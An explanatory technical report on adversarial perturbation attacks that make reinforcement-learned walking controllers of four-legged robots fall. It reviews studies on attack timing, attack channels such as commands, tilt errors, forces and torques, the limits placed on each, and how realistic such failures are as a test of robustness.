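# Sequential perturbation attacks on the walking controllers of four-legged robots

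## How a four-legged robot learns to walk, and what counts as losing its gait

A sequential perturbation attack on a walking robot is a series of small disturbances, timed to the robot's motion, that together make it fall. These attacks target learned controllers, also called policies, which are neural networks that turn sensor readings and commands into joint targets many times a second. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked one of the most dependable learned controllers, which had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. A second neural network, the adversary, gave the robot changing walking commands and added errors of at most three degrees to its tilt readings. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, first in simulation and then in a real-world test, which the researchers stopped early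 to protect the hardware.

### Why a trotting robot is always falling a little

A legged robot moves by pushing against the ground with its feet. Each leg alternates between stance, when the foot is on the ground and bears load, and swing, when the foot moves through the air to its next contact. The gait is the pattern of stance and swing across all the legs. Every motor acts on a leg joint, so the robot cannot directly control its trunk, called the base, which carries most of the weight and the sensors. Sanghvi points out in *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) that the legs give only partial control over the base, and no control over its position or linear velocity when all the feet are in the air.

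When a robot walks slowly, gravity will not tip it over as long as the point directly below its centre of mass stays inside its support polygon. This is the area inside an imaginary rubber band stretched around the points where its feet touch the ground. The distance from the point below the centre of mass to the edge of the polygon is the stability margin. *Make it Walk* (2026), a paper on LEGO walking machines, uses the support polygon rule so that the walkers can do without complex balance control. A four-legged robot can do much the same by crawling, lifting one foot at a time so that it always has a triangle to stand on.

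Crawling is slow, though. In a trot, diagonal pairs of feet alternate on the ground, and with only two feet down the support polygon shrinks to a line (*LeggedWalking on Inclined Surfaces*, 2023). The centre of mass cannot balance over a line for long, so the robot tips slightly to one side, and the next pair of feet has to land in time and in roughly the right place to catch it. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot without prescribing a gait, and it always learned to trot.

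A standard simplification, the linear inverted pendulum, gives a feel for how little time there is. It treats the robot as a point mass at a fixed height $h$ on a weightless leg. If $x$ is the horizontal distance between the mass and its support, then

$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{h}\,x$$

so the further the mass has moved, the faster it moves away. With $h$ at half a metre, a lean that has started to grow doubles about every 0.16 seconds. One centimetre becomes four in roughly a third of a second if nothing corrects it. A real robot has four legs and a body that can rotate, so the figure is only a guide, but it explains why a walking controller can never rest.

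### One control step, 0.02 seconds long

The controllers in the main study make these corrections 50 times a second. At the start of a step the software gathers an observation. For the simpler of the two controllers that Shi and colleagues attacked, it consists of 48 numbers:

| Input | Numbers | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Velocity command (forward, sideways, turning) | 3 | Operator or navigation software |
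| Direction of gravity relative to the base | 3 | State estimator |
| Linear and angular velocity of the base | 6 | State estimator |
| Joint positions | 12 | Joint encoders |
| Joint velocities | 12 | Joint encoders |
| Previous joint targets | 12 | The network's own last output |

The state estimator is the software that infers the base's tilt and speed from imperfect sensors. The direction of gravity relative to the base is a convenient way to express tilt, because it points straight down through the belly only when the robot is level.

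The network turns the 48 numbers into 12 joint targets, three for each leg. These are desired angles, and a motor needs a torque. A PD controller (short for proportional-derivative) supplies it, joint by joint:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot{q}$ the joint's speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it like a damper. The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the joint's stiffness and damping. This inner loop usually runs faster than the network. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rates of 200 to 1,000 times a second for the motors and 50 to 200 for the walking controller. The torques move the legs, the feet push on the ground, the base shifts, and the cycle repeats with a new observation.

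There may be very little between the network and the motors. Rudin and colleagues sent the network's targets straight to the joints of their real robot, without extra filtering or constraint checks. If the state estimator gets the direction of gravity wrong by three degrees, the network computes targets for a posture that the robot is not in, and the legs carry them out. If a robot with its centre of mass half a metre above the ground leaned three degrees about its feet, that centre would shift by 2.6 centimetres. The legs' movement shifts the base, so the next observation includes the effect of the last error as well as any new error.

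### Training by trial and error, in simulation

Nobody writes the network's rules by hand. They come from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the policy receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the expected total as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

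In this formula, $J(\theta)$ is the expected total for a policy with weights $\theta$, the terms $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), who built the controller from the Subterranean Challenge, set it to 0.996 in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. At 50 steps a second, a reward five seconds away then counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

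Rudin and colleagues' reward is the sum of nine terms. The main ones reward the robot for matching its commanded velocity, and an error of half a metre per second cuts the forward-and-sideways term from 1 to 0.37. Others penalise bouncing, rocking, large torques, jerky targets and knocks to the knees and shanks. No term penalises falling. When the base touches the ground, the run ends and the robot starts again, so the policy loses only the reward it would have collected had the run continued.

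The usual algorithm for the optimisation is PPO, proximal policy optimisation. Frey and colleagues describe it as predominant for walking controllers, and both of the attacked controllers come from it, one of them indirectly. PPO lets the current policy act for a while, estimates for each action an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ (how much better things went than expected from that state), and then makes the good actions more likely. To keep a single batch of experience from wrecking the policy, it limits the credit for large changes. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, write the quantity to maximise as

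$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Miki and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update earns nothing extra.

Training involves far too many falls to do on hardware, so it is done in simulation. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 1,500 updates, with 24 time steps per robot in each update. This gave about 34 days of simulated walking in under 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and walking requires only one pass through the network at each time step.

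Simulators never model friction, motors or sensors exactly, and a policy that fits its simulator too closely may fail on a real floor. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which randomly varies the physics, noise and pushes during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. Rudin and colleagues choose each robot's friction coefficient at random between 0.5 and 1.25. Every ten seconds they push the base, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s along each horizontal axis, and they add noise to every reading except the commands. Miki and colleagues also vary the masses of the body and legs, apply outside forces and torques, and occasionally make the feet slippery. According to Frey and colleagues, domain randomisation reduces performance somewhat, because the policy learns an average solution that suits no particular robot exactly.

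In Rudin and colleagues' set-up, the noise on the gravity direction reaches 0.05 per component, or just under three degrees of tilt for a vector of length one. So a policy can train on errors nearly as large as the ones that toppled the field-proven robot. But random noise changes at every step, so successive errors tend to cancel, whereas an adversary can hold an error in one direction for as long as that helps the attack. The experiments on retraining address whether domain randomisation protects against this.

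### The two controllers under attack

Both controllers in the main study walk the same kind of robot, ANYmal, a four-legged machine with twelve motorised joints.

Shi and colleagues trained the blind test policy themselves, using Rudin and colleagues' open-source code, and call it the didactic policy. It is a feed-forward network with two hidden layers. Its input is the single frame of 48 numbers in the table above, which includes no information about the terrain. Its only record of the past is its own previous targets, so it can distinguish the start of a long push from a brief knock only by their effects on the robot so far. Shi and colleagues chose it as a near-minimal example, so a fall by this controller is weak evidence about robots in the field.

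The perceptive field policy of Miki and colleagues is much harder to attack. It takes in 341 numbers at each step. Of these, 208 are terrain heights, with 52 sampled around each foot in rings with radii of 8 to 48 centimetres. Others record recent joint positions, velocities and targets. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) carries an internal state from one step to the next, so the controller can build up an estimate of conditions that no sensor measures directly, such as a slippery floor. A learned gate controls how much of the terrain data the controller uses.

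Its outputs also differ. Each leg has a gait generator, a clock whose phase cycles from 0 to $2\pi$ and moves the foot through a standard stepping motion. The network outputs 16 numbers, a phase shift for each leg and a correction for each joint, and software converts the result into joint targets for the motors. A stepping rhythm is therefore built in, whereas the blind test policy had to learn one.

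Training had two stages. First, a teacher policy learned through PPO, using information available only in simulation, including exact terrain, friction and outside forces. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher from noisy sensor readings like those available on the real robot. In 10% of the training runs, the height data was too noisy to be of much use, which taught the student to walk by feel when its terrain sensing failed. The real robot still climbed up and down two steps with its terrain sensors covered.

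The controller's field record makes the attack interesting. Miki and colleagues report no falls in any of their deployments, which included snow, forest, caves and a 2.2-kilometre mountain loop that the robot finished in 78 minutes. In the Subterranean Challenge, four robots using this controller covered more than 1,700 metres without a fall.

### Bad tracking, damage and falls

"Failure" covers quite different events in this literature, and an attack that achieves one of them may come nowhere near another.

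The mildest failure is poor speed tracking, in which the robot walks too slowly, drifts or turns the wrong way but stays upright. A success rate can hide the difference between this and a fall. Miki and colleagues tested their controller on steps of increasing height and counted a trial as successful if the robot got over within five seconds. On steps up to 30.5 centimetres high, in most failed trials the robot dodged the step sideways, and the rest had other causes, such as falling. An inspection company would count both dodging and falling as failed missions, but they pose very different risks to someone standing next to the robot.

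Other states can damage the robot while it is still on its feet. Shi and colleagues deliberately produced two such states, one in which the base struck a front leg and another in which a knee motor exceeded its torque limit when the robot landed on one foot. Such events need not lead to a fall, and a measure based only on whether the robot is upright will miss them.

Before a four-legged robot falls, its trunk tilts and shakes more from step to step, and its feet no longer land where they can support it. In this report, gait instability means this whole loss of controlled walking, from the growing tilt to the impact.

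Shi and colleagues define robustness by the severe end of this range, as a controller's ability to prevent failures under adversarial attack. They define a failure as an event that normally ends a training run, such as falling over or hitting something with the base. This definition suits a heavy machine, but it leaves out usefulness. A robot that ignored its operator and stood still might score very well, so a robustness result needs an accompanying measure of how well the robot follows commands. The result also depends on the strength of the attack, since surviving a weak adversary proves little. There is no formal guarantee to rely on instead, and Frey and colleagues list verifying and certifying the safety of these controllers as an open problem.

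### White-box and black-box access

What an adversary knows about the controller is separate from what it can disturb. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes white-box access as full access to the network's architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradients show how a small change in each input would change the output, so an attacker can use them to compute a damaging error directly.

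An adversary with black-box access can only interact with the controller and knows little or nothing about its weights. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes attacks that query the target repeatedly from attacks prepared on a substitute model and then transferred to the target. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a substitute from scratch requires the original training environment, and copying the target's behaviour requires either recordings of its inputs and outputs or the ability to query it.

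The method of Shi and colleagues is closer to a black-box attack than its results might suggest. Their adversary receives the same observations as the controller and learns from what the robot does next, so it doesn't need the controller's weights or gradients. But it needs a working copy of the controller to run repeatedly in a simulator, and the robot's current state during the attack. A manufacturer testing its own product already has both, while an outsider would have to obtain them.

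## What makes a perturbation attack sequential

An attack on a walking robot is sequential when the adversary acts many times during one run and chooses each perturbation after seeing how the robot is moving. The attack succeeds if the robot fails before the run ends, so a perturbation with no visible effect of its own can still be part of a successful attack.

Let $s_t$ be the robot's state at step $t$: its tilt, its speed, the positions of its joints and so on. The adversary applies a rule $\mu$ to that state and gets a perturbation $\delta_t$, within limits:

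$$\delta_t = \mu(s_t), \qquad |\delta_t| \le D, \qquad |\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}| \le R$$

Here $D$ is the largest size and $R$ the largest change from one step to the next, though some attacks have no limit on the rate of change. The robot takes its step with $\delta_t$ added to a command, a sensor reading, a motor signal or the forces on its body. It ends up in a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the adversary chooses again. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of failure states, such as lying on the ground, and $T$ is the last step of the run, the attack succeeds when

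$$s_t \in \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for some } t \le T$$

An attack on an image classifier alters one picture and succeeds if the classifier gives it the wrong label. A walking controller, however, can produce a bad output for 0.02 seconds and correct it in the next 0.02, so one wrong output is weak evidence that an attack has succeeded. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an attack on trained agents in general has to defeat the agent's end goal, which misleading a few of its decisions may not do.

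Random noise does not depend on the robot's state. A hard shove applies all its force at one moment, and the robot has the rest of the run to recover. A fault such as a weak motor changes the robot once and then stays constant.

Five seconds of walking contain 250 control steps. Even if the adversary could only push left or right at full strength at each step, it would have $2^{250}$ possible sequences to choose from, a number with 76 digits. Random testing tries almost none of them. This count does not measure how many of the sequences would topple the robot.

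### A spring that tips only under a timed force

A toy example shows how timing can do what force alone does not. Treat the sideways roll of the robot's trunk as a damped spring:

$$m\ddot{x} + c\,\dot{x} + kx = f(t), \qquad |f(t)| \le F$$

Here $x$ is how far the trunk has rolled from level, $m$ its inertia, $k$ the stiffness with which the legs pull it back, and $c$ the damping. The attacker controls $f$, up to a maximum of $F$. If the damping ratio, $c/(2\sqrt{km})$, is 0.1, the trunk rocks several times before it comes to rest. In each half-swing it crosses its resting point and goes 73% as far on the other side.

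A constant force $F$ moves the trunk's resting point to $F/k$. Measured in units of $F/k$, the trunk starts 1 away from this point, overshoots to 1.73 and settles at 1. If the attacker reverses the force at the first peak, the resting point jumps to −1 while the trunk is at 1.73, so the trunk is now 2.73 away and reaches 2.99 on the other side. Each further reversal adds less to the swing, which approaches a limit near 6.4.

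| End of half-swing | Roll under constant force (in $F/k$) | Roll when the force reverses at every peak (in $F/k$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 4.58 |
| After many | 1.00 | about 6.4 |

If the robot tips over at a roll of 2.5, the timed force topples it on the second half-swing. The constant force would have to be about 45% stronger to topple it at all. Reversing the force at every second turning point also fails, because the roll never exceeds 2.07. Random noise is even less effective. If the trunk rocks twice a second and the force takes a new random value between $-F$ and $F$ every 0.02 seconds, the roll has a standard deviation of about 0.46, so the tipping point is more than five standard deviations away.

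The result depends heavily on the damping. At a damping ratio of 0.5, the rocking peaks at 1.16 under a constant force and cannot exceed 1.39 under a perfectly timed one. An attacker therefore gains little from timing the force when the controller damps rocking quickly.

The toy model also leaves out most of what makes walking difficult. A robot's feet lift and land, so the support under the trunk changes several times a second. The robot can step to catch itself. Its controller reacts to the attack, which may save the robot or, if its sensor readings are false, push it further over. In the toy model, anyone who knew the spring's period could reverse the force on a fixed schedule without observing the trunk. A walking robot changes its rhythm as it recovers, so a fixed schedule would soon stop matching its motion.

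Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison on a simulated walking robot. A blind policy walked the robot forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground while forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis pushed its base. They tried four standard tests: a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions every two seconds, and a single 0.2-second impact. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary with the same force limit made the robot fail every time.

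For this controller, the pattern of the force mattered more than its size. The comparison is not quite even, because the adversary could change its force 50 times a second, and some of its advantage may come from that speed rather than from observing the robot. Speed is unlikely to explain all of it, since an adversary limited to five changes a second toppled the same controller in a separate test, though it could also alter the walking commands.

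### Planning ahead

The definition covers both greedy adversaries, which do as much harm as possible at each step, and adversaries that do less damage now so they can do more later. Researchers studied this difference in games and simple simulations first, and only later in realistic four-legged robots.

In an early case, *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) trained a network to add small changes to the images received by agents that had learned to win the video game Pong. The changes steered the agents towards a different goal, hitting the middle fifth of the opponent's line with the ball. No single altered image could achieve that, because the ball has to travel across the screen and the paddle has to be in the right place when it comes back. Training the network required access to the agents' gradients, which is more than the adversary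 of Shi and colleagues needs.

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much planning ahead helps an attacker. They compared two attackers that perturbed the agent's actions with the same total budget. The myopic attacker used an equal share of the budget at every step, on the perturbation that seemed most harmful at that moment. The look-ahead attacker ran a copy of the agent and its environment 5 or 10 steps into the future and divided the budget unevenly over those steps. It then applied the first perturbation and planned again with the remaining budget.

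On a simulated lunar lander, with a budget of 3 spread over five steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the agent's score. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack also worked, but the look-ahead attack lowered the score much more. The advantage shrank at high budgets, where either method was enough. Looking ahead also generally did better on simulated walkers, but the myopic attack was sometimes effective on a two-legged one. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the walker's larger number of joints and the tight coupling between them. Four-legged robots have even more joints, so a myopic attack may sometimes be enough against them too.

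In a simulation by Shi and colleagues, an adversary attacking the perceptive field policy first turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase, then toppled it. The turn itself did no harm. On flat ground, where turning the robot gave no advantage, the adversary attacked directly.

An adversary can also use a memory of its own earlier perturbations. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does this with a network that attends to short and long stretches of the past. On video games, simulated control tasks and simulated football, it did about 3% better than earlier attacks that plan for future reward. The gain may be small because the current state already reflects most of what the earlier perturbations did, as the roll and speed of the trunk do in the spring example.

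### Otomo's experiment with faults that never change

A perturbation that stays the same for the whole run is the clearest contrast to a sequential attack. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) searched for the most harmful constant perturbation to the motors of two simulated robots. They were less concerned with malicious attackers than with physical faults and modelling errors, which hardly change from one second to the next.

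Their perturbation multiplies each joint's torque by a constant:

$$a'_{i,t} = (1 + \delta_i)\,a_{i,t}$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the torque that the controller asks for at joint $i$ and step $t$. The number $\delta_i$ has no time index. An attack strength of 0.3 means that every $\delta_i$ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so a motor may deliver anything from 70% to 130% of the requested torque. The extra torque still rises and falls with the gait, because it is proportional to what the controller requests. But nobody chooses its timing.

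The simulated robots were Ant, which has four legs and eight joints, and Humanoid, which has two legs and 17 joints. Both had learned to walk forward through PPO. Otomo and colleagues treated the controllers as black boxes. For each set of torque errors they tried, they simulated 100 walks and averaged the reward. They compared three ways of searching for the worst set.

- Random search draws sets of errors at random and keeps the most harmful.
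- Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates, 120 for Ant and 255 for Humanoid. It makes a new candidate by adding a multiple of the difference between two others to the best one so far, mixes the result with an existing candidate, and keeps the mixture if it is at least as harmful.
- Numerical gradient descent nudges one joint's error at a time to see how the reward changes, then moves all of them in the direction that lowers it.

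Each method had about 21 hours for Ant and 37.5 hours for Humanoid. Differential evolution found the most harmful errors on Ant and converged fastest. On Humanoid it did no better than random search, because no method found anything that worked.

Otomo and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations at each strength from 0 to 0.5, in steps of 0.1. Ant's reward fell sharply at strengths of 0.3 and above, but Humanoid's did not change at any strength. At a strength of 0.5, the worst errors for Ant barely changed the torques in one leg (−0.01 at the hip and 0.09 at the ankle) and raised those in the other three by 33% to 49%. The largest increase was at the hip of the leg that contributed most to walking. That leg then pushed upwards too hard, and Ant tended to fall.

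It seems odd that the four-legged Ant is more fragile than Humanoid. Otomo and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. Humanoid may have learned to avoid falling because it fell so often during training, whereas Ant could stand easily from the start. Joint torques may also affect Humanoid's walking less because it has fewer feet on the ground.

The reward formulas may account for part of the difference between Ant and Humanoid. Both subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the torque, measured after the attack has altered it. Raising a torque by 49% therefore more than doubles its penalty, even if the robot walks just as well. The penalty's weight is five times as high for Ant as for Humanoid, and Humanoid receives five points for every step it stays up, against one for Ant. Some of Ant's lost reward could come from a larger torque penalty rather than from worse walking.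 A count of falls would have separated the two effects.

Shi and colleagues object that extreme torque failures are rare in practice, that Ant is a simplified model and that nobody checked the results on a real robot. Ant has two joints per leg, while ANYmal has three. The experiment still shows that a constant fault can be enough to unbalance a learned gait, at least in simulation. It also shows that an ordinary search can find such a fault, since the fault in Ant consists of only eight numbers. An attack that chose eight new numbers at every step of a five-second run would have to choose 2,000 numbers.

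### When to strike

An adversary can act at every step, or save its perturbations for the moments that matter most. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) turned this into an explicit problem by giving each perturbation a switch $b_t$, which is 1 if the attacker strikes at step $t$ and 0 if not:

$$\bar{s}_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \qquad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

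Here $\bar{s}_t$ is what the agent sees and $\Gamma$ is a cap far below the length of the run. Solving this exactly is infeasible for long runs, so the method attacks whenever the agent strongly prefers one action over the others. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes a method by Kos and Song that attacks when the agent's estimate of its future reward is high.

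These rules can pick the wrong moments. In a driving simulator, Sun and colleagues found that the preference rule tended to attack on the straight, where the agent was confident and could easily recover. Their method predicted where the car would be a few steps later and tended to attack near a corner, where the car was already unstable. Altering one step there did as much damage as using the preference rule to alter about 80 steps out of 400.

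They also trained an adversary to choose when to attack simple simulated robots. To cut the reward sharply, it needed one step on a one-legged hopper, three on a two-legged walker and five on a running figure called HalfCheetah. Each step took about 4 milliseconds, so the longest attack lasted about 20 milliseconds. But at each step the adversary could make the agent take almost any action. An adversary that can shift a tilt reading by at most three degrees has much less power per step, so these counts can't be used to estimate how quickly a small perturbation could topple ANYmal.

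Scattered strikes also require access to the robot at arbitrary moments throughout a run. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider this unrealistic and limit the attacker to one short window of consecutive steps. On simulated robots, their attacks on the agents' observations worked as well as scattered ones, so someone with a brief connection to a robot might do as much harm as someone with a permanent one. Attacking on consecutive steps also suits walking, where a lean takes several steps to build up.

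Waiting for a good moment does not always help an attacker. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) tested a learned adversary that could only block a controller's signals. On a pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole, it attacked from the first step in every run, in one unbroken block. To crash 95% of runs, it needed 34 and 35 time steps respectively, against 30 for a simple attacker that started at once and kept going. On a simulated drone, it needed 31 where the simple attacker needed more than 80. It usually started almost immediately there too, and its advantage came from how it arranged its interruptions. A controller holding a pole upright is in much the same situation at every moment, so waiting should gain little. Walking is different because every stride has moments when fewer feet bear the weight.

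### Does the gait have weak moments?

In the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) argues that an attacker who follows the rhythm of a robot's steps could topple it with very little effort, because the robot has less support while a leg is in the air and a foot may slip just after it lands. Sabouri cites Shi and colleagues as having shown that "gait phase-dependent vulnerabilities can be systematically exploited".

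Shi and colleagues did not show that. They report no analysis by gait phase, and they neither sort their perturbations by leg position nor test the same perturbation at different points in the stride. In support, Sabouri cites the result that attacks through several channels succeeded where attacks through one channel failed, but this result is not about timing within a stride.

Their adversary could well have learned to time its perturbations to the gait, since its inputs against the perceptive field policy included 13 numbers describing the phase of the gait generator. But it may not have used those inputs, and the limit on how fast it could change its perturbations would have made precise timing difficult. Each perturbation could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so a full reversal took at least 0.4 seconds, though smaller changes could follow a faster rhythm.

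*Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) calculates the positions and speeds from which a simplified model of the four-legged Mini Cheetah can keep its balance. The model's 0.3-second gait cycle is divided into six slices, and the set of safe states changes from slice to slice. A push that is harmless at one moment could therefore be dangerous a tenth of a second later. The set also depends on the gait, since the model can keep its balance from one particular state when trotting but not when bounding or pacing. A learned controller may recover better or worse than this model predicts.

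For learned controllers, the most relevant measurements come from simulated two-legged walkers. In *Understanding the Stability of Deep Control Policies for Biped Locomotion* (2020), these walkers withstood pushes early in a leg's swing better than pushes late in it. After an early push, the foot tended to land further from where it would have landed without the push, which suggests that the walker used the remaining time to move it. A trotting four-legged robot has two feet in the air at once and more ways to catch itself, so the size of the effect may be different.

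It would not be hard to measure how much an attack on a four-legged robot depends on its timing within the stride. In *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators*, Zhang, Heim and colleagues (2024) staggered simulated pushes on learned Mini Cheetah controllers to cover the whole gait cycle. A similar test on ANYmal could delay an attack that topples the robot by different fractions of a stride and count the falls at each delay. Training a second adversary without the gait generator's phase would show whether that information helps, although the adversary could still infer some of the rhythm from the joints.

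## Where perturbations enter, how large they may be, and who could apply them

An attack channel is a place in the control loop where an adversary can introduce a perturbation. Shi and colleagues used three: the walking commands, the estimated orientation of the base, and outside forces. Otomo and colleagues used a fourth, the joint torques. The robot's perception of the terrain is a fifth, which Shi and colleagues left for later work. Unintended errors and disturbances also occur in all five channels.

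| Attack channel | Ordinary cause of trouble | Limit against the perceptive field policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | Careless operator, faulty navigation software | ±0.5 m/s forward and sideways, ±0.5 rad/s turning |
| Estimated orientation | Estimator drift | ±3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
| External forces | Pushes, payloads, stumbles, slips | ±15 N on the feet |
| Joint torques | Worn or weak motors | Not attacked |
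| Terrain perception | Bad height map | Not attacked |

The channels differ in how much of the perturbation shows up in the controller's inputs. A push moves the base, and the sensors register the movement, so the controller can react to it. A weak motor leaves its joint short of the target angle, which the joint encoders also register. An orientation error is more dangerous because the controller corrects a tilt that isn't there and so creates a real one. A bad command involves no false reading, since the controller receives it accurately and tries to follow it.

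The commands are limited to a slow walk and a gentle turn of about 29 degrees a second, either of which any operator might request. They become dangerous when given in an awkward order, such as a sudden reversal while the robot is already leaning.

Shi and colleagues applied outside forces to the base when attacking the blind test policy, to imitate shoves and payloads, and to the feet when attacking the perceptive field policy, to imitate stumbling and slipping. A force of 15 N is about 3% of the weight of a 50 kg robot, which is mild compared with a real slip. When such a robot trots, each of the two feet on the ground carries about 245 N, so with a friction coefficient of 0.5 the floor can supply up to about 120 N of sideways grip per foot. Stepping on something slippery can remove most of that grip at once.

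Terrain perception is the least explored of the five. Shi and colleagues suspect that it is vulnerable, because the perceptive field policy takes in so many terrain heights, but they doubt that their method is the best way to generate so many false values at once. They plan to try generative methods instead.

Corrupted sensor data can also affect a robot's walking indirectly, through its velocity commands. *Sensor Adversarial Robustness Training for Robot Dogs under Perception Attacks*, a student poster by Manuel, Norton and colleagues, describes a robot dog with two layers of control. The upper layer detects obstacles and sets a velocity, and the lower layer controls the walking. The team used the upper network's gradients to alter its sensor data so that it misidentified the free space and set unsafe velocities, which the walking controller received as ordinary commands. The poster reports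 completed navigation tasks, not falls, and gives two contradictory accounts of how the robot coped with random noise, so it is better evidence that this route exists than of how large the effect is.

### A tenth of the maximum per step

Each perturbation can change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step. The commanded speed can therefore change by up to 2.5 m/s per second, the orientation error by up to 15 degrees per second, and the force on a foot by up to 75 N per second.

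Shi and colleagues set these limits from experience with robots in the field. They consider it useless, for example, to test a 50-kilogram robot with a force of 10,000 N, about 20 times its weight, or with commands that change by 100 m/s every second, 40 times their limit. A fall under these conditions would not show how the robot copes with normal work.

Only the orientation limit in the table is supported by a measurement, and the others rest on judgement. The limits apply to each value separately, so the adversary may use the largest tilt error, the hardest turn and the strongest tug on a foot at the same time.

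### How wrong the tilt estimate gets on a flat floor

Shi and colleagues did not perturb the joint encoder readings because modern encoders, which measure joint angles directly, make negligible errors. The robot's tilt is estimated partly from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure rotation and acceleration. This estimate is less accurate because IMU readings are noisy and the estimator's model of the robot never matches the real machine exactly.

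Shi and colleagues measured the resulting error as the robot walked over flat indoor ground. They compared the estimated orientation with the true orientation from motion capture, which tracks the robot with cameras around the room. The error peaked at almost 3 degrees. According to earlier research they cite, such errors tend to grow considerably on uneven or slippery ground outdoors, or when something disturbs the robot.

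This is good support for the size of the limit, because an attack that stays within 3 degrees uses errors that the robot already makes on an easy floor. The rest of the attack is less well supported. Shi and colleagues give the peak error but no statistics on how long the error stays near it, whereas an adversary can hold its error there. They do note that the real error seldom alternates between positive and negative, and they use this as a reason to prefer smooth attacks.

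The adversary's perturbation of up to 3 degrees may combine with the estimator's existing error. On a real robot, the total error could then exceed 3 degrees, or be smaller if the two errors cancel.

The reason for leaving out the encoders holds for accidents but not for sabotage, since a sensor that is accurate in normal use may still be easy to mislead. *SoK* (2025), a review of security research on humanoid robots, cites experiments in which interference biased magnetic encoders and IMUs, and argues that the results apply to any robot with the same type of sensor. Sabouri names encoders, IMUs and foot contact detection as targets on four-legged robots, but cites no experiments on them.

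### Ordinary values in an extraordinary order

An obvious objection to these attacks is that a sequence of perturbations can be unrealistic even when each one is realistic. An operator may turn the robot sharply, an estimator may be off by 3 degrees, and a foot may catch on something, but these events may never all occur by chance in the one order that topples the robot.

How much this matters depends on how likely each disturbance is to arise by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that a fall takes eight suitable disturbances in a row within three seconds, and that each has a one in ten chance of arising by accident. The whole sequence then has a one in 100 million chance. A robot that walks 1,000 hours a year goes through 1.2 million three-second stretches, so it would fall this way about once in 80 years. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would have about 12 of these falls a year. If each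 disturbance instead had a one in a hundred chance, the fleet would have one such fall about every eight million years.

Shi and colleagues call the risk of meeting such failures in operation "non-negligible" but do not estimate it. Their reasons are that the attack also worked on the real robot and that it used tilt errors similar to measured ones, neither of which is evidence of how often such failures occur. The perceptive field policy had no falls in any of the deployments that Miki and colleagues reported, which suggests that dangerous sequences are rare in practice, at least over the distances those robots covered.

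The calculation above assumes that disturbances arrive independently of each other and of what the robot is doing, which is probably too optimistic. If a foot slips, the tilt estimate tends to get worse just when the controller most depends on it. An alarmed operator may then jerk the joystick. Each disturbance makes the next one more likely, and they arrive when the robot is already unstable.

Some natural forces also vary with the robot's posture, as an adversary's do, although they are not chosen to topple it. *Magnet-Aware Control of Legged Robots* (2026) considers robots working near powerful magnets, which pull on the robots' steel parts. The pull changes with the robot's position, pose and joint angles, whereas the usual methods for recovering from pushes assume a force that is brief, sudden or constant.

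Shi and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that safety depends on the worst case, which can be measured by the mildest sequence that makes a robot fall. They also say that when a well-developed controller fails in the field, the cause is often a combination of factors. They give no count of real failures to support this second claim, but it fits their finding that perturbing any single channel within the limits did not make the robot fall under the perceptive field policy.

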